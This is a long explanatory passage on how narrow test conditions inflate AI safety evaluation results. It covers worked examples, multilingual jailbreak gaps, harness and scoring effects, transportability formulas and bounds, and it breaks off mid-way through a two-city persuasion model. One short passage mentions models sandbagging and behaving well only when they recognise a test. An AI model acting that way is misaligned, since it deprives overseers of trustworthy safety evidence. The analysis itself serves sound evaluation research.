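# Scope gaming in AI safety evaluations: how narrow test conditions inflate safety evidence

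## Declared test scope and how narrowing it changes a result

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system produces harmful outputs or has abilities that someone could use to cause harm. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model and usually publish the results in a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards at release. Regulators, customers and outside researchers then treat the results as evidence of how the system will behave in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a safety evaluation as an inference from performance on the test to behaviour under conditions that the test did not include. Evaluations also measure stand-ins for harm rather than harm itself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody stages a biological attack to learn whether a chatbot would help with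 one. Evaluators instead check whether the model gives relevant information, or whether it shortens the time a volunteer needs to draw up a plan.

Someone has to choose the conditions of every test: the questions, their language, the people asking, the tools and safeguards in place, and the rule for calling an answer harmful. The declared scope is the set of conditions under which a developer says it ran the test and says the result holds. The deployment population is the full mix of users, inputs, settings and system configurations in real use. The claim is whatever the developer says or implies about the system based on the test. A reader of a safety result therefore has three sets of conditions to compare: those tested, those claimed and those of real use.

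"Scope gaming" means choosing narrow test conditions because they make the result look better, then letting the result be taken as evidence about wider use. The label is descriptive, not an established term. The nearest term in the literature is "threat-model coverage gap", from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026). It means the difference between the population that a test's designers had in mind and the population that the system reaches, whatever the reason.

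Workado, a US company, advertised a detector of AI-written text as more than 98% accurate across all types of text. According to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice from the US Federal Trade Commission, the underlying model was trained only for academic writing, while the company's users submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text, the detector was right about 53% of the time, little better than guessing. This consumer-protection case concerned accuracy, but a safety figure can also fail to hold when a system is used outside the conditions in which it was tested.

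### A worked example

Take a chatbot and one kind of harmful answer. The harm rate is the share of uses, or of test cases, in which the chatbot gives that answer. Suppose the rate is 0.2% in English and 2% in other languages, and that 40% of use is in other languages. A developer that tests only in English finds 0.2%. The rate in use is the average of the two rates, each weighted by its share of use:

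0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.12% + 0.80% = 0.92%

Over a million conversations, a reader who took the test at face value would expect 2,000 harmful answers, but users would get 9,200, or 4.6 times as many. Of those, 8,000 would be in untested languages.

The English test contains no error. Running it on ten million prompts would make the 0.2% figure more precise but would add nothing about Swahili. The English figure understates the overall rate by the untested share of use multiplied by the difference between the two rates: 0.4 × 1.8 points, or 0.72 points. A narrow test therefore distorts the result little when few people use the system outside the tested conditions, or when the system behaves the same there. A developer can often get the untested share from its usage logs, but the difference in rates is harder to find because measuring it requires the omitted test. Whether a reviewer can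 still reweight the figure or put bounds on it is a separate formal question.

### Ways to narrow a test

The numbers above are invented, and real gaps between languages vary a good deal. Gaikwad ran 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave no unsafe responses in English. Machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375. The test was small and used machine-made labels, and it cannot show whether weak safeguards or translation errors caused the unsafe responses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a larger study, also found a gap in some open models, four of which failed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on translated prompts as on the English originals.

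*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, and found that the gap between widely and rarely written languages was now within 1% either way for the leading commercial models, those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even a gap of that size can matter when the harm is rare. If the chatbot's rate were 0.2% in English and 1.2% in other languages, its overall rate in use would be 0.6%, three times the English figure. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two open models in ten languages by government AI institutes from several countries. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, but the models did worse on privacy in English. An English-only test of privacy would have made them look less safe than they were in some other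 languages.

A test result also depends on who uses the model during the test. If a red team (testers who play the attacker) fails to get dangerous help from a model, that result holds only for attackers no more skilled than the team. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, judge that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state with money and specialists. Similarly, a medical chatbot that does well on questions phrased by doctors may serve patients worse. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, cites a benchmark in which all five models gave less information when the same clinical case was presented as a patient's query rather than a physician's consultation.

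People seldom use a bare model. Developers wrap it in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, and add memory, filters and a system prompt with standing instructions. Each of these can be on or off during a test. In one cybersecurity evaluation described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the production harness and system prompt. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that this figure is specific to that evaluation. Still, if a developer tests a model inside its own product, publishes the low rate, and sells access to the same model for customers to build into their own products, the rate in those products could be much higher. Added components can also make a model measurably less safe. Gringras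 tested six models on four safety benchmarks and found that one common arrangement, which splits a question into pieces for separate model calls and then merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average.

A test that the evaluators gave up on early looks just like one that the system passed, so a lack of effort is easy to overlook. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in a security benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. They conclude that a test can show the least a model can do but never the most. A cap on the length of a run, counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), has a similar effect. If the claim is about the model's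 ability, a cap that stops the model short makes the measurement wrong. If the claim is about the model under that cap, the measurement is sound, and the problem that *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies is external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the study.

Evaluators can also remove cases after choosing them and before scoring, often for good reasons. Gaikwad started with 100 requests and left out the 25 about copyright because the model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba, so those items measured language skill rather than safety. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports results for the 190 of 300 harmful behaviours that passed a series of quality filters, and limits its findings to behaviours of that kind. Removing cases can also lower a harm rate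 with no change in the system. Suppose a chatbot fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, and the developer sets aside 100 prompts as ambiguous, including 12 of the failures. The failure rate falls from 2% to 0.9% (8 of 900). Failures are likely to be more common among ambiguous prompts, so this can happen without bad faith.

A model's measured harm rate also depends on the rule for what counts as a failure. Kaur notes that the scoring rule determines what is counted, so a stricter judge that flags borderline answers yields a higher rate from the same outputs. In the joint test by the government institutes, the automated judge, itself a language model, often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. Human annotators marked those answers as unacceptable. In Japanese, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses. Gringras found that a cruder scorer, which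 looks for refusal keywords, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings in one part of the study. The result also depends on how attempts are counted. A developer can report the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in ten tries, and the two numbers can differ widely.

The last of these choices concerns time. A developer tests one version of a system in a particular month, then fine-tunes the model, adds tools or opens the product to new countries. Users change as well. If other languages grew from 40% to 60% of the chatbot's use, the rate in use would rise from 0.92% to 1.28% even if the model stayed the same. The security benchmark result above also became outdated quickly, although only the tooling around GPT-4 Turbo had improved.

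Three other faults can inflate safety evidence whatever the test's scope. Training on test items raises a score because the model has already seen the questions. A model that underperforms on purpose (sandbagging) hides an ability that the test was properly set up to find. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards.

### Scope in a safety case

Work on safety cases gives the fullest account of how a developer should state its scope. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system poses acceptably little risk in a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long relied on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and divides a case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets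 them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. An objective might be that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.

On their account, the scope begins with a detailed specification of the system and how people will get access to it, such as through the developer's own servers or by downloading the model. It lists which later changes the safety case still covers and which require a new one. It also records a time limit, such as two years; assumptions, such as that a safeguard withstands attempts to get around it; and excluded uses, such as medical diagnosis. In their sketch of a case, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and must prepare a new case once the system has used up that margin. Most ways of narrowing a test fit somewhere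 in this list. The rule for counting failures fits less well, and a reader would have to look for it in the evidence.

Buhl and colleagues point out that developers release general-purpose systems for open-ended use, and that no one can examine every way such a system might cause harm. This may get harder as systems grow more capable, so they suggest that safety cases may need a narrower scope, such as one case per application instead of a single case for general release. They also say that assessment methods may improve enough to keep the scope broad, and they think a broad scope benefits both developers and society when the assurance is real. Narrowing the scope is therefore a reasonable response to the limits of testing, but a developer could also do it to avoid testing where its system is weak, and the two would look the same on paper.

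The main way to tell the two apart comes from a footnote in the same work, which notes that a safety case may need to explain how the developer will keep people from using the system for purposes outside its scope. Without such a measure, adding a sentence such as "this assessment covers English" changes only the document, and people can still use the product in other languages.

### Legitimate and misleading narrowing

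A narrow scope is legitimate when the claim and the permitted use are as narrow as the test. If the chatbot's developer tests in English, claims safety in English and blocks conversations in other languages, 0.2% is the right figure. But the block has to work. If a language filter stopped nine in ten conversations in other languages, the combined rate for the English conversations and those that got through would be about 0.31%, more than 50% higher than the declared figure.

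Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that institutions should rely on an AI system only within the scope that the evidence supports. Their example is software that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. There is good evidence that the software detects the disease, but the claim that it can guide treatment in a given clinic needs separate evidence. When the evidence for a claim fails, they say the institution should gather more evidence, narrow the permitted use or withdraw the claim.

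A test may also be narrow to isolate one risk. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity evaluations mentioned above with reduced safeguards to learn what the models could do and what protection a release would need. Those conditions deliberately differ from a customer's. The result misleads only if someone presents it as the rate customers will encounter, and it would then probably overstate the risk.

Narrowing a test misleads when the claim or the use is not narrowed to match. This rarely involves an outright false statement and does not require one. A system card can give the English figure under the heading "harmful responses", mention the language of the prompts in an appendix, and leave readers to apply the number to everyone. Disclosure helps, and the reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has entries for the actors and system boundaries in scope and for deployment settings that the test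 represents poorly. But a developer can fill in the template truthfully and still offer the product to the 40% of users whom the test left out. Accurate disclosure makes that gap easier to find but does not reduce the 0.92%.

### Why intention is hard to prove, and often unnecessary

Scope gaming as defined above includes a motive, and motives rarely show in a published test. The English-only developer may have wanted a low number, or it may have had an English benchmark available, no annotators who read Bengali, and a release deadline. Gaikwad traces the coverage gap to similarly mundane causes: small groups of teams in a few countries write the standard benchmarks in English and carry over the assumptions of the places where they work. Outsiders usually cannot tell which explanation is right, because they see the test the developer published and not the wider ones it considered, or ran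 and left out.

A reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the claim without deciding whether the developer narrowed the test deliberately or was short of time. The chatbot's rate in use is 0.92% either way, and the remedy is still to test the missing languages, restrict the use or weaken the claim. US consumer law works in much the same way. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a case starts from a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer. The FTC charged that Workado's accuracy claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The final order, as the FTC summarises it, requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence when it makes a claim of effectiveness.

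A developer's state of mind does matter when penalties depend on it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids developers of the most capable models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its English figure would still have to show that offering that figure was reasonable for a product with 40% of its use in other languages. That depends on the same comparison between the conditions tested, the conditions claimed and the conditions of actual use.

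## Formal conditions for carrying a test result to deployment

A test result from one population applies to another if the two are alike in every way that affects the result, or if someone can correct for the differences. Transportability is the formal question of whether such a correction exists and how to calculate it. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked out the theory for the kinds of experiments common in medicine. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that earlier writing consists mainly of "threats", or reasons why a result might not carry over. They wanted "licensing assumptions", or conditions that permit the transfer if they are true. They suspect that researchers prefer threats because citing one looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. A system card can have the same fault. The warning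 "Results may not generalise to other languages" gives a reviewer no specific claim to dispute, as "the failure rate is the same in Hindi as in English" would.

### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim begin with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. Los Angeles is the source population, where researchers can run experiments. New York is the target population, where they can only observe. New Yorkers in the example are older on average, and the treatment may work differently at different ages. If age is the only difference that matters, the effect in New York is

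P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

P is a probability in the source population and P\* is a probability in the target population. The treatment is x, the outcome is y and the age group is z. The expression do(x) means that experimenters assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of outcome y among people in age group z who received treatment x in the Los Angeles trial, and P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. Σz means "add up over all age groups". The formula therefore averages the trial's results for the age groups, weighting each by that group's share of the target population. Demographers have used this method, called standardisation, for about a century. The chatbot's 0.92% came from the same calculation, with language in place of age.

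Pearl and Bareinboim provide a way to tell when the calculation is right. They start from a causal diagram, which shows variables as points and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. A selection diagram adds square nodes, labelled S, that point to any variable whose causes might differ between the two populations. In the example, the only S node points to age. Leaving out an S node for the outcome makes the substantive assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, note that an analyst who pointed an S node at every variable would have no basis for carrying anything over.

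The diagram also shows what researchers have to measure. A set of variables is "S-admissible" if, once those variables and the treatment are fixed, knowing which population a person belongs to gives no further information about the outcome. If researchers have measured such a set, and the treatment does not affect the variables in it, the formula above holds. They can ignore any difference between the populations that has no path to the outcome in the diagram. For more complicated diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm produces a correct formula whenever one exists.

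Reweighting by the wrong variable can make an estimate worse. In a second version of the example, nobody has recorded age, but the researchers know each person's language skills, which tend to rise with age and have no effect on the outcome. If the two cities have the same age mix and New Yorkers acquire the skills younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The same could happen with the chatbot if its failures depend on how difficult a request is, and the 2% rate in other languages arose because those test prompts came from a harder collection. If real users of those languages ask ordinary questions, the true overall rate could be close to 0.2%, and reweighting by language would wrongly give 0.92%. Evaluators cannot tell from the test data alone whether language or difficulty explains the higher rate. Pearl and Bareinboim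 conclude that transportability depends on causal knowledge as well as statistics.

Weighting is more complicated when the treatment itself changes the variable used for weighting. For example, a biological marker such as cholesterol can lie between a drug and a disease. Under certain assumptions about what differs between the populations, the right weights are then P\*(z | x), the mix of marker levels among people in the target population who take the drug. Conversation length is a similar variable for a chatbot, because the model's answers influence whether users keep talking. If a developer weights a new model's results by the conversation lengths in an older model's logs, the new model may change that mix once it is deployed.

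Pearl and Bareinboim deal only with differences that arise naturally. They leave differences created by how a sample was drawn, including those created by scope gaming, to the literature on selection bias. If a developer selected its prompts by language alone, the same formula still works, because the prompts within each language remain a fair sample. But if the developer dropped prompts after seeing the model fail on them, selection depended on the outcome. The measured failure rate in English is then too low even for English, and reweighting across languages can't correct it.

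### The same conditions in terms of potential outcomes

Statisticians and epidemiologists usually state these conditions without diagrams. They write Yᵃ for a person's potential outcome, which is the outcome that person would have if given treatment a. They write S = 1 for people in the study and X for people's measured characteristics. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists the conditions for applying a study's results to a target population.

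One condition is conditional exchangeability, which means that among people with the same measured characteristics X, the potential outcomes do not depend on whether a person was in the study. In the chatbot example, the chatbot would have to fail on the Swahili test prompts at the same rate as on the Swahili prompts that users send. If X records only language, the condition does not hold when test prompts are shorter or more polite than real ones and the model responds differently to them.

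Another condition, overlap (also called positivity), requires that every kind of case in the target had some chance of entering the study. An English-only test violates it for every other language in the target.

Degtiar and Rose also require that the study and the target use the same version of the treatment and measure outcomes in the same way, and that taking part in the study does not alter the effect. For an AI system, these conditions mean that users get the configuration the developer tested, that the same scoring rule applies, and that the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Reweighting can correct for too few Swahili speakers in a test, but not for a different harness, a more lenient judge or less effort, because those choices change the failure rate within every group.

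A reviewer also cannot weight by a characteristic that completely separates the test from deployment. In Degtiar and Rose's example, someone who wants to apply results from a study in teaching hospitals to community clinics cannot adjust for hospital type. Likewise, if every test ran without web access and every user has it, the reviewer must either argue that web access makes no difference or ask for more tests.

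Overlap is fairly easy to check, for example by comparing the tested languages with those in the usage logs. Exchangeability is harder to check because nobody collected the outcomes needed to do so. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) describes it as untestable and recommends exploring how the conclusions would change under different degrees of violation. Field results can sometimes show afterwards that exchangeability failed, as the economist Hunt Allcott found with energy-saving programmes.

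### From a treatment effect to a harm rate

Most of this theory concerns treatment effects, which compare outcomes with and without a treatment. A harm rate describes one system and has no comparison group. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) gives the conditions for carrying over a closely related quantity, the error of a prediction model. Researchers in this set-up have outcomes from the source population but know only the characteristics of people in the target population. A reviewer with a developer's test results and a breakdown of its users is in the same position.

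They need two conditions. Cases with the same measured characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, and every combination of characteristics in the target must be able to occur in the source. Random assignment drops out, because there are no treatments to compare. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines the general quantity as the expected loss in the target population. If a harmful answer has a loss of one and any other answer a loss of zero, the expected loss is the harm rate:

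R\* = Σz r(z) × P\*(z)

R\* is the harm rate in deployment, r(z) is the share of test cases of kind z in which the system produced the harmful outcome, and P\*(z) is the share of deployment cases that are of kind z. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes the same sort of transfer for purely statistical relations, such as a classifier's output, where no experiment is involved.

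Steingrimsson and colleagues call a characteristic a "prediction error modifier" if the model's error varies with it, as the chatbot's does with language. When the mix of such characteristics differs between source and target, the source figure can be too high or too low. In their illustration, the source figure is over-optimistic because the cases on which the model does worst are the most common in the target. A developer who wanted a flattering result would look for that combination.

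Although a harm rate needs no control group, it can require measuring more variables than a treatment effect does. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, show why with an invented Finnish trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline. In their model, high blood pressure and a gene variant both affect a person's risk. The programme lowers the risk by 40 percentage points in people with high blood pressure and by 0.1 points in everyone else, whatever their genes. Researchers could therefore predict the programme's effect in the United States from the share of Americans with high blood pressure alone. They would also need data on the gene variant to predict how many Americans would decline, with or without the programme.

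A safety test has the same asymmetry. Evidence that a safeguard helps can carry over to deployment even when evidence that the system is safe does not. Suppose a new filter lowers the rate of harmful answers by 0.1 percentage points in every language, from 0.2% to 0.1% in English and from 2% to 1.9% in other languages. An English-only test would measure the filter's effect correctly but miss the higher rate in other languages. Whether the effect carries over depends on how the safeguard works. A filter that halved the rate in every language would remove ten times as many harmful answers per conversation in the other languages as in English. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) separates the baseline risk from the change that a treatment makes to it, and shows that a ratio of risks for a whole population depends on both. A harm rate includes the baseline, so a reviewer has to account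 for everything that raises or lowers it.

### Reweighting the chatbot's result

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 test prompts, of which 95% are in English and 5% in other languages. At the chatbot's true rates, 19 of the 9,500 English prompts fail and 10 of the 500 others fail. The raw rate is 29 in 10,000, or 0.29%. In use, the mix is 60% English and 40% other languages. Each English prompt should therefore count 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63 times, and each of the others 0.40/0.05, or 8 times:

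(19 × 0.63 + 10 × 8) / 10,000 = 92 / 10,000 = 0.92%

The correction more than triples the reported rate and requires no new tests. The developer could have made it, and so could any outsider who knew the result for each language group and the mix of those groups in deployment. Outsiders may have only aggregate figures about users, however. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) presents a method that works from such figures under the same assumptions about exchangeability and overlap.

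The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because most of it comes from ten failures counted eight times each. Ten failures in 500 prompts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 1% and 3.6%, which puts the overall rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.6%. Lu and Basu (2024) prove the general result for treatment effects in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*: the smallest achievable variance of the estimate grows without limit as some group's chance of entering the study approaches zero.

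A few well-chosen tests help a great deal. Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, consider experiments that use students in place of professional programmers. If a study already has plenty of students, they advise recruiting a few senior engineers rather than many more students. The chatbot's developer would likewise learn more about the overall rate from another 500 prompts in other languages than from another 50,000 in English.

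Missing labels can undermine the calculation even when the mix is known. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers evaluations in which the population shifts and outcomes are observed for only some cases. It focuses on medicine, where doctors order a diagnostic test for only some patients, but notes that feedback on language models is often selective too. For instance, if human reviewers look only at conversations that an automatic filter has flagged, the failures that the filter misses are absent from every group's rate. The paper's method corrects for the shift and the missing labels together, provided that the recorded characteristics explain which cases received a label.

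### Bounds when part of use is untested

Now suppose the developer tests no prompts in other languages. The weight for those prompts would be 0.40 divided by zero, and there would be no results to weight. Frattini and colleagues write that no statistical method can recover the effect in a group that had no chance of selection. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) gives the example of an HIV trial that admits only patients whose count of a certain immune cell is below a threshold. Even if researchers knew exactly how the treatment works below the threshold, they would need an added assumption to infer anything about patients above it.

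The data do still limit the overall rate. Let w be the share of use that the developer did not test, p the failure rate in the tested part and q the unknown failure rate in the untested part. The overall rate R is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

R = (1 − w)p + wq

Since q is a rate, it can be no lower than 0 and no higher than 1. Putting in those two values gives

(1 − w)p ≤ R ≤ (1 − w)p + w

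For the chatbot, the untested share w is 0.4 and p is 0.2%, so the overall rate lies between 0.12% and 40.12%. It would reach the upper end if every conversation in another language produced a harmful answer. Nobody would expect that, but the English data don't rule it out. The width of the range is always w, so running more English prompts doesn't narrow it.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied this reasoning early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. With no assumption about everyone else, the possible infection rates spanned more than 99.5 percentage points. Manski and Molinari then assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people. They considered this highly credible because testing sites mostly required symptoms or contact with a known case. Together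 with assumptions about the accuracy of the tests, it narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

The corresponding assumption for a safety test is that the untested cases fail no more often than the tested ones. This is reasonable when a red team has looked for the hardest prompts, and it would lower the chatbot's upper limit from 40.12% to 0.2%. But when a reviewer suspects that a developer picked easy cases, the plausible assumption is that the untested cases fail at least as often as the tested ones. That raises the lower limit from 0.12% to 0.2% and leaves the upper limit at 40.12%.

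| Assumption about the untested languages | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% to 40.12% |
| They fail at least as often as English | 0.20% to 40.12% |
| They fail no more often than English | 0.12% to 0.20% |
| They fail at most 4.4 times as often as English | 0.12% to 0.47% |
| They fail at most 10 times as often as English | 0.12% to 0.92% |

A reviewer could cite published evidence for the limit of 4.4 times, which is the largest gap among the four open models singled out in *How I Aligned Your Model*. But evidence about other models does not establish a limit for this chatbot, which fails ten times as often in other languages. Its true rate of 0.92% therefore lies outside the range.

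Assuming smoothness can also narrow the range. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) assumes a limit on how fast the average outcome can change as a measured quantity changes, and uses results near the edge of the region without data to bound the outcome inside it. Suppose a developer tests conversations of up to 50 turns and finds a failure rate of 0.5% at 50 turns. If the rate rises by no more than 0.1 points for every ten further turns, it is at most 1% at 100 turns. The approach suits quantities such as conversation length or the number of tokens in a run. It is harder to apply to languages, which have no obvious order or distance between them.

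Even a small test can lower the upper limit on the failure rate more than many assumptions can. If the developer drew ten prompts at random from real use in other languages and none failed, the failure rate there would be below about 26% at 95% confidence. The upper limit on the overall rate would drop from 40% to about 10.5%. With 300 prompts and no failures, it would drop to about 0.5%. This chatbot would probably not pass the larger test, because at a failure rate of 2% it should fail on about six of the 300 prompts.

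### Sensitivity analysis and the evidence it needs

A sensitivity analysis varies an uncertain assumption and records how the conclusion changes. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) does this for clinical trials by varying the assumed difference in average outcomes between participants and non-participants after adjusting for measured characteristics, so analysts do not have to name the unmeasured factor responsible. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) extends the idea from averages to whole distributions of outcomes.

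For the chatbot, let d be the difference q − p between the untested and tested failure rates. The overall rate is then p + wd, or 0.2% + 0.4d. A reviewer can use this to calculate how large d would have to be to change a decision. If the highest acceptable overall rate is 0.5%, d can be at most 0.75 percentage points. The chatbot is therefore unacceptable if it fails in more than 0.95% of conversations in other languages, a little under five times the English rate. The developer and its critics can then focus on whether the rate in other languages exceeds 0.95%, which testing in those languages would settle.

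Lu and Basu include this step in a fuller procedure. They divide the target population into people the study's rules excluded, people the study could have included but rarely did, and people it represents well. They estimate the effect in the well-represented group from the data, use sensitivity parameters for the other two groups, and combine the results, weighting each group by its share of the target population. They applied the procedure to trials of treatments for opioid addiction, with patients in a 2021 national treatment dataset as the target. A safety report in this form would show how much of the deployment population each part of the evidence covers.

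Analysts still need a way to choose which values to try. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) suggests using the groups in the study as a benchmark. It compares the missing group with an observed one by share of the target population and by how strongly membership correlates with the size of the effect. If the chatbot's developer had tested French and German as well as English, a reviewer could leave out German, see how far the overall estimate moved, and ask whether leaving out Swahili was likely to matter more. The benchmark depends on which groups were tested, so a developer that tested the languages in which its model was strongest would also make omitting the others look harmless.

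Manski and Molinari object that sensitivity analyses often calculate a single answer under each of several strong assumptions, none of which is realistic in many applications. They prefer to start with weak assumptions that most people would accept, report the full range of answers that follows, and strengthen the assumptions only where there is a reason to. In the chatbot example, a developer that presented results for gaps of one, two and four times the English rate would appear thorough, but all three answers would be too low. Each limit on the gap needs its own evidence, such as a pilot test in the missing languages or data from an earlier version of the same system.

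A decision is sometimes possible even when the range is wide. Mukundan and colleagues propose that, when evidence supports only a range, regulators should ask whether the proposed action is justified throughout it. A rate of 40% might be tolerable if the harm were a clumsy translation users could easily spot. If the harm were dangerous medical advice, the same range would rule out use in the untested languages until they were tested.

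### Does open-ended use have a known distribution?

The transport formula requires the target's mix of cases, P\*(z), and the bound requires the untested share, w. Mukundan and colleagues object that for open-ended conversation with a language model, nobody may be able to justify either number. Writing down a probability distribution over inputs does not show that future inputs will follow it. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's previous answers, the interface and the work they are trying to do. They argue that where developers cannot justify an assumption about future use, an average over a benchmark cannot be defended as a guarantee.

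Some statistical methods for AI testing assume a known relationship between test cases and deployment cases. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for deciding when to stop testing. The rule places an upper limit on the probability that the next case will reveal a kind of failure the developer has not yet seen, and the limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. The basic version draws test cases from a fixed deployment distribution, and an extension allows for known differences between the test mix and the deployment mix. The guarantee does not cover cases that users later bring from outside the assumed deployment distribution.

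Users may also change their behaviour because of the system. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often rare failures will appear as use grows, in the hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. It acknowledges that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model and that new abilities may lead users to use it in new settings. If attackers learn that the chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Swahili, they will switch to Swahili. This changes the language mix, and it also changes the failure rate within Swahili because the prompts there are now more hostile. Reweighting with last year's figures would miss both changes.

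OpenAI has published some evidence on how much such changes matter in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, though one was too low by a factor of 21. For that release, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real technical environments. Had the environments matched, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

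For ordinary chat over a few months, an outdated mix of users was a moderate source of error. Forecasts based on conversations from 2023 and 2024 were still somewhat useful, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent data. But the main experiments left out business accounts, customers who build on the model through its API, and conversations with file attachments. They also replaced only a single reply, so they could not show how users would have responded to the new model over several turns. Williams and colleagues caution that usage can change and that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

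Mukundan and colleagues answer their own objection by restricting the system's use. A bounded workflow, in which a system performs a set task for known people through a known interface, may support a defensible model of its inputs. For example, a hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge notes has years of those notes, can count them by language, ward and length, and can draw a random sample to test. For other uses, Mukundan and colleagues recommend testing particular scenarios and making narrower claims. They want regulators to require explicit boundaries on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence connecting the tests to each boundary, and continued monitoring for changes. The hospital's model of its inputs would no longer apply, for instance, if staff began asking the system for treatment advice.

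A developer of an open-ended product can still make its results depend much less on the mix of users by testing every group and publishing the rate for each. If it has tested both language groups, and the rates within them are stable, the chatbot's overall rate must lie between 0.2% and 2% whatever languages people use. If the developer can also show that other languages make up between 30% and 60% of use, the range narrows to 0.74% to 1.28%. Readers cannot adjust a single average when the users change, because it doesn't show the rate for each group.

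## Models and experiments in which the researcher picks the sample

Reweighting or bounding a result takes the tested sample as given. A reader who knows that the person choosing the sample wanted a particular answer must also decide how far to discount a good result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, study this as a game between a researcher, who wants a treatment approved whether or not it works, and an evaluator, who wants to approve it only if it works well enough. Their main example is a drug trial, but they also cite Hunt Allcott's energy-saving trials, in which the sites tested first tended to show the largest effects.

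### The two-site model

The population lives in two cities of equal size, Milan and Copenhagen. In each city the treatment works either for everyone (an effect of 1) or for no one (an effect of 0). Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and the effects in the two cities are independent. The evaluator cares about the average effect across the population, which is then 0, 1/2 or 1.

The researcher treats one person in one city and reports that person's health afterwards. The reported figure is the treatment's effect plus the person's baseline health, which is also 0 or 1 with equal probability. A result of 0 is bad, 1 is middling and 2 is good. A middling result is ambiguous because the treatment may have worked on a sick person or done nothing for a healthy one.

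If the researcher picks the city at random, a bad result shows that the treatment failed there. The chance that it works in the other city is still one half, so the evaluator's estimate of the average effect is (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4. A good result shows that the treatment worked there, so the estimate is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. A middling result leaves the estimate at its pre-trial value of 1/2.

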